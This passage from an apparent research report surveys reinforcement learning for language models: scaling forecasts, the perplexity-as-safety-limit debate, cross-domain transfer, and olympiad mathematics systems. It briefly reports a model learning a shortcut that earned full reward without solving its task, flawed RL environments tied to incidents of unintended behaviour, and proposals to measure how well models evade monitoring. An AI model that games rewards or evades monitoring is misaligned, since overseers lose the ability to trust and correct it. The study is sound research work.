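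Another choice was how precise to make the arithmetic in the model's last layer. To save time, some chips generate the model's attempts while others update its weights. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who fitted the curve before this change would have taken 0.52 for the limit, though rounding error was part of what kept it that low.

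The researchers then took the complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within the margin of error, and the choices mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling. The precise arithmetic, which had added nine points in the earlier recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but helped again on Scout. The effect of a change therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so a developer can't calculate a new ceiling by adding up separate improvements.

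The ceiling, A, is a forecast for one model, one set of problems and one way of training. Increasing the model's output limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computing power. A laboratory that changes its model and recipe every few months gets a new curve each time, and the formula doesn't predict how much the ceiling will change. Khatri and colleagues list laws covering model size, pretraining and training data as future work.

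The curve also does not predict collapses. In the researchers' version of DeepSeek's recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers exceeded the length limit. They found that runs usually became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off, so this share is useful to monitor.

### Other benchmarks, other domains and agents

Khatri and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2024, the competition used to evaluate o1 and R1-Zero. Scores rose with more training, and the larger model did better. But the researchers did not forecast AIME scores in the same way, and they suggest that outside benchmarks may be poorly suited to studying predictable scaling.

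In the paper's runs that used fewer attempts per update, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. A developer who tracked only that pass rate, which is the quantity being forecast, would not have noticed that the benchmark scores had stalled. Larger batches avoided the problem, and the paper reports that the two kinds of score generally moved together.

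In a run that mixed mathematics and programming, each subject followed its own curve. The ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when the model trained on mathematics alone, a difference within the margin of error. Programming had a ceiling of 0.615 and a much lower B (1.09 against 2.05), so its gains came more gradually. Khatri and colleagues call these results preliminary. The model trained on both subjects, so the run doesn't show whether training on one would have improved the other.

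They left agents, which take many actions before receiving a score, to later work. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that agents may behave differently from models solving mathematics problems. In its experiments, agents trained with RL stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that base models usually caught up. This suggests that a base model's success over many attempts is a less reliable guide to what an agent can eventually learn, although the experiments did not test the ScaleRL curve.

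Even a curve that fits well predicts only the average pass rate. If that rate rises from 0.60 to 0.61 on 1,000 problems, the model may have gone from never solving ten of them to always solving them, or it may have become slightly more reliable on hundreds. Developers can also fit curves only for abilities they have thought to test.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A model can be evaluated on how well it predicts text, without anyone listing abilities in advance. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values being better. To calculate it, one averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then raises *e* to the power of that average. The average itself is called the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity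 is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He disagrees with the view of AI as ordinary software built from "a diverse set of techniques targeting specific capabilities". He thinks these techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. This fits the finding that RL on ordinary mathematics mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

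OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on internal code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki, who proposes the measure, expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not predict which ones: "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

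Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers perplexity without making the model any better. A fair comparison would have to correct for this.

### Why skills learned in environments can be missing from perplexity

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the RL stage. OpenAI's figures describe base models, so a developer could train one of them with RL on software tasks for a year without changing its figure.

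Measuring perplexity again after RL would not solve the problem, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, while an environment measures what the model achieves by its own actions. A coding agent may become much more useful by learning to run the tests before submitting its work, yet get no better at predicting the next token in a programmer's file. Most tokens in that file are routine, and the few decisions that determine whether a repair works have little weight in the average. RL also makes a model's output less varied, so the model may give a lower probability to other people's ways of writing, and its perplexity could get worse as its skill improves.

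*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity, even on the same questions, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so its preferred answer is always correct. The other gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, which it gets wrong. The second model still has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity, at 1.11 against 1.67.

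OpenAI's models show how much capability can differ at similar loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's internal score of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss and attributes much of their 22-point difference to RL.

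The pattern may extend to several years of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which may distort the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and connects this with reasoning models and RL. The timing matches only roughly, since OpenAI announced o1 five months later.

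At the end of November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much of models' progress occurs without a fall in perplexity. He measured the perplexity of the base models of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on text from after their training, correcting for differences in tokens. Among models with equal perplexity, the score on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models regardless of perplexity. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. That share includes the effect of everything that improves a model without lowering its perplexity, such as fine-tuning on better examples and longer reasoning, so the share due to RL environments is smaller, by an unknown amount. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity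 could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models.

Kaplan, though, expects that under a cap companies would shift more of their effort to RL, where he sees a greater risk that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure. They support a cap as one measure among several, but think that today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

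Kaplan also wants companies to track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measurements would include the gains from RL. But a company can take them only after training the model, so they would show an unexpected jump only after it had happened.

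## Controlled experiments: does training on one domain improve others?

R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, code, science and logic together, so its results don't show which tasks produced which gains. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. If training on mathematics also improved legal reasoning, a developer who built only mathematics environments would get a better legal reasoner without aiming for one. If gains stayed within the trained subject, a list of the developer's environments would be a fair guide to where its next model will improve.

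### Training on one subject

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first compared 18 open RL-trained models, all trained by other people, with the models they were trained from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

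Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the domain they were trained on, and six improved outside it. One model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code, its training domain, and lost 23 elsewhere, but the gain probably came at least partly from RL correcting the format of its answers. Its starting model had solved only 0.5% of MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, while a smaller model from the same family solved 67.3%. The larger one can hardly have been that much worse at programming, so the grading program probably couldn't read its answers.

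In a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered other scores by 1.81. It seems to have helped with programming, since the LiveCodeBench score rose from 17.5% to 20.3%, but the score on FinBench, a financial test, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. None of the three copies made a statistically significant gain across the two domains it wasn't trained on.

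Tests within the same domain sometimes responded differently to the same training. Training on code raised the score on one programming test, BigCodeBench, from 11.2% to 25.3%, but lowered the score on another, HumanEval, from 65.2% to 53.0%. The copy trained on knowledge questions earned 71% more reward by the end of training, yet it got worse at the knowledge tests overall and better at mathematics. Its scores on two medical tests also diverged, falling from 26.1% to 22.1% on MedQA and rising from 61.6% to 63.6% on PubMedQA. FinBench scores fell after all three kinds of training, so the fall after mathematics training may have had little to do with mathematics.

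The measurements are also noisy. After one pass through the data, the model from Hu and colleagues' first mathematics run scored 87.1% on the MATH-500 test, while the model from a second, longer run scored 72.6%. Given that gap, a difference of a point or two between domains means little.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a much more encouraging result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy with RL on mathematics problems alone, rewarding correct answers. They trained another copy to imitate solutions that a bigger model, Qwen3-32B, had written for the same problems, keeping only solutions with the right answer. The table gives percentage scores.

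| Test | What it measures | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming-contest problems | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medical knowledge | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions about a text, in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
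| IFEval | following format instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL on mathematics improved every score in the table, but some of the gains are suspiciously large. Both kinds of training raised the planning score from about 11% to more than 65%, which suggests that the base model had mostly failed to answer in the expected form. Any practice at answering questions can greatly improve the scores of a model that has only been pretrained.

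In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the result depends on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on 48,000 of the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Part of the difference may be because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from practice at answering and more to lose. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not consistently improve its other scores.

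The effect of training on mathematics on a model's performance in another subject therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the mathematics problems.

### Own attempts and other people's solutions

In the table, imitation nearly matched RL on competition mathematics but hurt performance on other tasks far more. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Models trained with RL more often carried their gains over to other tasks, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation.

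To compare so many models, the researchers divided each model's average relative gain on other tests by its relative gain in mathematics. This index can mislead. Two of their own imitation-trained models averaged 45.3% and 45.2% on the other reasoning tests but had index values of 68.6 and 741.5, because the second had hardly improved at mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide, and RL also does better on those.

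Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that an example solution trains the model towards one method, in wording that isn't its own. RL rewards any attempt that succeeds, so it strengthens all the working methods the model already uses and largely preserves its preferences among them. If this is right, the damage from imitation should depend on how different the teacher is from the student. When Gemma imitated solutions written by a Qwen model, it got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the same family as the teacher, got worse on many tests but beat the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond.

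Imitation can still raise the targeted ability more than reinforcement learning does, as DeepSeek found when it trained a model with 32 billion weights to imitate R1. A developer may accept the side effects of imitation or repair them with further training.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared the two methods on questions whose type and complexity they could vary separately. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables and how they influence one another, then asks for a probability. An association question might ask how likely it is that a sprinkler ran, given that the grass is wet. An intervention question might ask how likely the grass is to be wet if somebody turns the sprinkler on. A counterfactual question might ask how likely it is that the grass, which is wet, would still have been wet if the sprinkler had not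 run. A question's complexity is the number of variables that affect its answer.

One study used either RL or imitation to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on 8,000 questions of one type (association, intervention or counterfactual), then tested them on all three. At the two larger sizes, RL beat imitation on the types that the model had not practised. RL also did better on the practised type when it was association or intervention, but did worse at every size when it was counterfactual. RL was generally better on complex questions, and imitation on simple ones.

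The comparison is biased towards RL because the imitation-trained models learned to give answers without written working. A 32-billion-parameter model told to reason, with no extra training, did better on two of the three types than the same model after imitation training. Much of RL's advantage may have come from writing out the steps.

Whether RL helped depended on what each model did before training. To answer these questions, a model has to add up probabilities over all the variables that the question doesn't mention. The two larger models learned to do this one or two variables at a time, instead of in a single large sum, and made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. Before training, the smallest model also tried to work through the sums but almost always got them wrong, and RL taught it to guess instead. On counterfactual questions, no model attempted the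 method that works, so RL had nothing to reward, and a hint describing the method made little difference.

### Familiar task, unfamiliar problems

A model may fail to transfer a skill even when the task stays the same. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) reversed the string puzzles of Yuan and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a short program and its output, and asked it to find two of the several inputs that could produce that output.

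After RL, the model was right about 90% of the time, even on programs it hadn't seen before. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the question asked for between three and six inputs, but fell to 6% on programs that changed the length of the string. The model's approach also changed. It worked backwards through the program 85% of the time on familiar problems, but less than half the time on the three hardest test sets. When it didn't work backwards, it guessed entire strings one after another, often until it ran out of space.

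Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that had a single solution. These were no harder overall and less like the test problems, which asked for several solutions. Accuracy on familiar problems hardly changed, but the model worked backwards almost twice as often on unfamiliar ones and solved many more of them. Increasing the share of single-solution problems further made the model work backwards even more often but lowered its accuracy, because it got less practice at finding several solutions.

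Models trained on two different sets of problems can score the same on familiar problems and very differently on new ones. Testing them on problems held out from the training data, as Khatri and colleagues did, would not reveal the difference.

A model can also score well on the task it practised while using a poor method. Alam and Rastogi used the same Qwen model for their two combinatorial problems and tested it on lists of lengths it had not practised. In the first problem, the model has to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap. They rewarded only the size of the set, but the model also got better at naming the right activities. The share of problems for which it named them correctly at least once in 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64%.

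The second problem asks for the longest series of increasing numbers that one can pick out of a list without changing the order. After RL, the model gave the right length more consistently but remained poor at naming the numbers. It soon stopped writing out any reasoning. Alam and Rastogi tried to predict its answers from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers go up. These features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's answers, but 74% after RL. The model had apparently learned to estimate the length from features like these, and a good estimate earned the same reward as a solution.

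### Evidence for broad transfer

Games provide some of the best evidence that training can transfer widely. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games for 100 steps. The model sees each game as a grid of text characters and chooses a move each turn. They used the same recipe to train one copy on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes algebra, geometry and logic.

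| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The game-trained model's gain of more than seven points over the untrained model is impressive, since the puzzles require a direct answer and the games do not. Its lead over the mathematics-trained model is small, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02 points, and the mathematics set had only 100 problems. Reasoning Gym also has a category of games, in which the game-trained model did best. The results on recent mathematics competitions and software repair were inconclusive.

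*When Domains Interact* (2026) found almost the opposite. Training on mathematics strongly improved performance in other subjects, training on science improved it moderately, and training on logic problems and puzzles hardly helped. The two results may not conflict, because "puzzle" could refer to different kinds of tasks. Models trained on the same subjects in opposite orders also ended up with very different average scores.

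Training on mathematics can also help with puzzles. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it raised Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Qwen therefore solved more of these problems than before, rather than only solving the same ones more reliably. Gemma's success rate with one attempt, however, fell.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the source of the reward independently. RL on ordinary chat questions, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics problems with checked answers. Rewards based on checked answers did little for open-ended writing, whatever the training questions were. The runs were short and the models answered without extended reasoning, so these results may not apply to a run like R1-Zero's.

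### Shared steps and shared methods

Hu and colleagues think that training on one domain improves another when the two require similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one model solve 1,470 test problems and another label each step of the solutions, for instance as planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between each pair of domains, where zero means identical mixes. The difference was 0.18 for mathematics and code, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 for code and knowledge questions.

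The distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer is asymmetrical, although it fits the finding that training on mathematics helps with code. In the single-domain runs, training on mathematics helped code more than training on code helped mathematics. Training on knowledge questions also improved performance in mathematics, but training on mathematics did not improve performance on knowledge questions.

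A shared step is also not enough for training on one task to improve another much. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build binary search trees, which arrange numbers so that a program can find them quickly. It then tested them on k-d trees, which do the same for points in space. The basic skills carried over only weakly. Gains were also modest when the original tasks were reworded in everyday language, such as a story about spaceships travelling through tunnels between planets.

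Alam and Rastogi tried training a shared step directly. The standard way to schedule activities begins by sorting them by finishing time, so they rewarded correct sorting. The model started giving the sorted list as its final answer, and its scheduling accuracy fell to almost zero. Rewarding both sorting and correct schedules restored scheduling accuracy but did not improve sorting on the test. The models that scheduled best sorted the activities correctly only about 2% of the time, so they were solving the problem some other way, without the sub-skill a person would have listed.

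Cheng and colleagues look at whole methods instead of single steps. They had a language model identify the method used in each of Qwen's solutions to 240 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. After training on mathematics, the average number of distinct methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the solutions after training used a method absent from the 16 attempts before training, though a larger sample could have included it.

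They then built a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a method and then carries it out. Under their assumptions, RL keeps the methods that the training problems most support, drops the others, and preserves the original proportions among those it keeps. Suppose a model facing a new problem would derive an equation 50% of the time, search through the cases 30% of the time and recall a fact 20% of the time. If the training problems support deriving and searching equally, and recall less, the model will afterwards derive 62.5% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.8), search 37.5% of the time and never recall. It will therefore do better on problems that need a search but be unable to solve those that need recall, even though training never penalised recall on problems of that kind.

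This theory explains how the same training can help with one subject and harm another. It also explains why two models differ, since they start with different preferences. Predicting a result with it would require a list of the methods that work on each problem and a measure of how closely the model associates the new problem with those it practised. The theory assumes both are given.

### What the base model makes possible

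The preferences that a model starts with come largely from pretraining. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, prove a limit on how far RL can move away from them. They start from the usual goal of the training, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single question with a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal trained model is the base model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by the same factor, a = e^(1/β), and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. If Q is the base model's chance of answering correctly, then:

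chance after RL = aQ ÷ (1 − Q + aQ)

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*. The table shows the result for *a* = 100, an invented value.

| Chance before RL | Chance after RL | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 49.3 |
| 9.1% | 90.9% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 99.0% | 49.0 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9.9 |

The gain from RL is largest when the model already succeeds about one time in eleven. At lower rates RL has few successes to reinforce, and at higher rates there is less room to improve. Long answers are a particular problem because the chance of getting the whole sequence right can shrink exponentially with its length.

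The proof is correct but shows less than its conclusion that GRPO "cannot discover completely novel solutions" may suggest. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so Q is never exactly zero. Many recipes also drop the penalty, which removes any fixed limit on a. If a developer replaces the reference model with the partly trained one, training can multiply the odds again. The remaining limit is practical, and it is also why builders look for tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%.

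The proof also assumes the model can change its answer to one question without affecting its answers to others. Transfer happens because all the answers come from the same weights. The formula therefore gives the most that RL could improve the model's answer to a question, but it can't be used to predict whether training on a different question will help or harm that answer.

Ni and colleagues tested the role of pretraining with small models built from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The task was to apply a chain of simple operations to a string. Models pretrained on chains of one and two steps failed completely on chains of three, and RL did not help. When pretraining included some three-step chains, RL raised accuracy by 8 to 39 points, with larger gains when there were more such examples. Models that had learned two operations separately could not combine them, even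 after RL. When examples combining operations made up just 2.5% of pretraining, models reached 75% accuracy before any RL.

In one experiment, by contrast, models trained only on chains of two and three steps scored 0% on single steps, but RL on single steps raised their score by about 6 points. Every longer chain includes single steps, so the models already had the ability, but the test did not detect it. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has no ability for RL to build on.

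In commercial models, the gains from RL also seem to depend on earlier training. In the same study, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on MATH-500 and by 5.2 on PharmDB, a test about drugs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 1.4 and 16.7 points. Differences in pretraining are a plausible reason, but neither developer has published enough about its training data to confirm it.

### How much the training changes

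A simpler explanation is that a model forgets in proportion to how much training changes it. Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed the model's token probabilities and its internal activity for the same input. On both measures, RL generally changed the model less than imitation did. The words whose rank shifted most after RL were mostly logical ones, such as "but" and "so". Imitation also shifted the rank of many words unrelated to the mathematics.

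The size of the internal shift does not explain the scores, however. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was nearly the same after RL (36.9) as after imitation of solutions with extended reasoning (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2% after RL and 21.1% after imitation. The direction of a change evidently matters as well as its size. Measuring the weights would not explain the scores either. Huan and colleagues point out that a large change in weights may leave a model's answers unchanged, while a subtle one can alter its internal activity considerably.

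### How much one score can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that RL receives little information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the model passes only 2% of the time, the average is about 0.14 bits, because failure is the expected result. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its accuracy scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, about 660 kilobytes. Pretraining corrected the same model's predictions on 14.8 trillion tokens.

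A few bits of training signal are far too little to teach a model medicine or law, but they may be enough to choose among habits it already has. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that RL on one or two mathematics problems worked as well as RL on thousands, and also improved reasoning outside mathematics. One of the problems was simple algebra that the base model could almost solve already, and the answer used for grading was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). The model cannot have learned much mathematics from this, so it must have become more likely to use abilities it already had.

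The argument explains why practice in mathematics can improve reasoning in general without adding medical knowledge. But we can't use it to predict which habits a model will learn in training, since the model that learned to guess and the model that learned to sum over one variable at a time received the same kind of score.

Pang and Wang apply the idea of information to the steps within an attempt. Suppose a puzzle's only solution is a six-digit string. There are a million candidates, so finding the solution takes about 20 bits of information. Working backwards through the program fixes one digit at a time, which yields 3.3 bits per digit and takes six steps. Guessing entire strings eliminates one candidate per guess and takes half a million guesses on average. With ten digits, working backwards takes ten steps, while guessing takes about five billion guesses.

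A step that rules out more candidates raises the chance of success by more. Pang and Wang show that, averaged over many attempts, GRPO gives such steps more credit even though it uses only the final score. This suggests that building tasks on which guessing fails can encourage methods that carry over to other problems. When Pang and Wang shortened the maximum length of an answer or added restrictions to the puzzle, the model worked backwards more often on unfamiliar problems, as they had predicted.

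The effect on ordinary mathematics was modest. Across six tests, the average score was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on the original puzzles and 39.8% after training on the mixture. Two of the six tests were AIME papers, on which one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### Predicting a new pair

None of these explanations lets a developer predict whether practice in one new domain will improve performance in another. Pass rates come closest. Measuring them before training takes little compute and shows where a model has some ability that RL could bring out, but it doesn't show which kind of practice will bring it out.

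*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) estimates transfer during training. The training algorithm calculates the direction in which the weights should move for each domain. When the directions for two domains are similar, a step that helps one should also help the other. The method combines this transfer estimate with a measure of how much the model is currently learning from each domain to choose what the model practises next. The estimate covers only domains for which the developer already has tasks, and only the next steps of training.

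Forecasts made early in a run are also less reliable for subjects the model isn't training on. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves like those of Khatri and colleagues to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended them to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but uneven for coding and planning. In practice, developers who want to know about transfer have to do a trial run and test the result, and they will find only the side effects they have tests for.

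It is hard to say how much of this applies to the largest systems. The biggest model in the single-domain training experiments had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero, and most had 14 billion or fewer. The runs were also short, with about 1.6 million attempts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and about 100,000 in Creus Castanyer and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between practised and unpractised question types generally narrowed as models grew. Hu and colleagues saw no clear trend with size, but found that the gap widened with longer training before levelling off.

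Some of the small-model results probably exaggerate transfer. A base model that has never learned to answer in the expected form can gain 50 points on a planning test from any kind of practice, but a leading developer's model has already made that gain. In other ways, the experiments may understate transfer. A larger model has more rarely used abilities for RL to bring out by accident. Leading developers also train on many kinds of environment at once, including office and software tasks, whereas these experiments mostly isolated one subject. Training on the same mathematics problems had opposite effects on two models of similar size, so transfer effects measured on Qwen would be a poor guide to a model hundreds of times larger.

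## Olympiad mathematics: purpose-built provers, general models and the forecasts

Leading developers rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, but in mathematics they have pursued one ability by two routes and tried both on the same outside test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, school students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. A program can compare a number with an answer key, but a proof may run to several pages and fail because of a single gap, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training.

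### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

Google DeepMind avoided the difficulty by having its system AlphaProof write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, add them, and rearrange the result as 2(m + n + 1). Lean rejects the proof if the algebra contains a mistake.

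This makes Lean close to a perfect grader. Unit tests check a program on only some inputs, and grading against an answer key gives full marks for a lucky guess, but a proof that passes Lean establishes the statement in every case. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand. However, if somebody translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the system may earn its reward for proving something else.

AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. The system searches through possible steps to prove or disprove each statement (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The language model trains on every proof that Lean verifies, which helps it solve harder problems. People had written very little mathematics in Lean, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned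 a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later described the method in *Nature* (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and a press summary from Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. Wrong translations probably did little harm during training, since the system could still practice by disproving false statements.

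Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on these problems for weeks to prepare for the IMO, and kept training it during the contest. The system generated variations of each contest problem, proved those it could, and learned from the proofs until it found a full solution. RL has nothing to reinforce when a model never solves a problem, but the model can learn from easier variations that it does solve. This was very precise targeting, since AlphaProof in effect built a small training environment around a single problem.

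At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and left both combinatorics problems unsolved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, so the systems would have scored less under the students' time limits.

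A separate system makes steering easy, because nothing AlphaProof learned could change how a chatbot behaved. But AlphaProof could not do anything outside Lean.

### General models reach gold

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general language model had solved the first five of that year's IMO problems in ordinary prose, within the students' time limits. Both models scored 35 points, the gold cutoff. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions and had to agree on each score.

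The two companies gave different accounts of how much they had trained for the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind started from Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several solutions in parallel. The company added RL on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave the model a curated collection of good solutions, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

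In posts collected in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model", and his colleague Jerry Tworek wrote that OpenAI had done "very little IMO-specific work". Alexander Wei, who led the project, said that it had gone beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards, but did not say what had replaced them. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that a team of three worked on the project for two months.

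By its own account, OpenAI did little work specifically for the olympiad, but Brown also wrote that it had spent months "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", which it would use in future models too. Both companies therefore developed the ability deliberately. Google DeepMind targeted the olympiad itself, at least in part, while OpenAI targeted mathematics and work that is hard to check, and used the olympiad as a test. If OpenAI's account is right, its training should also have helped outside mathematics, but the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of this.

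The special training may also have added less than the headlines implied. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave the same problems to models that were already public. Given four attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the hardest of the five and earned substantial partial credit on two others. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports this result, along with a professor's claim to have reached gold with the same model only by organising its attempts differently. Much of the ability seems to have existed already, and the new training seems to have made it reliable, as in most of the smaller experiments on RL for mathematics.

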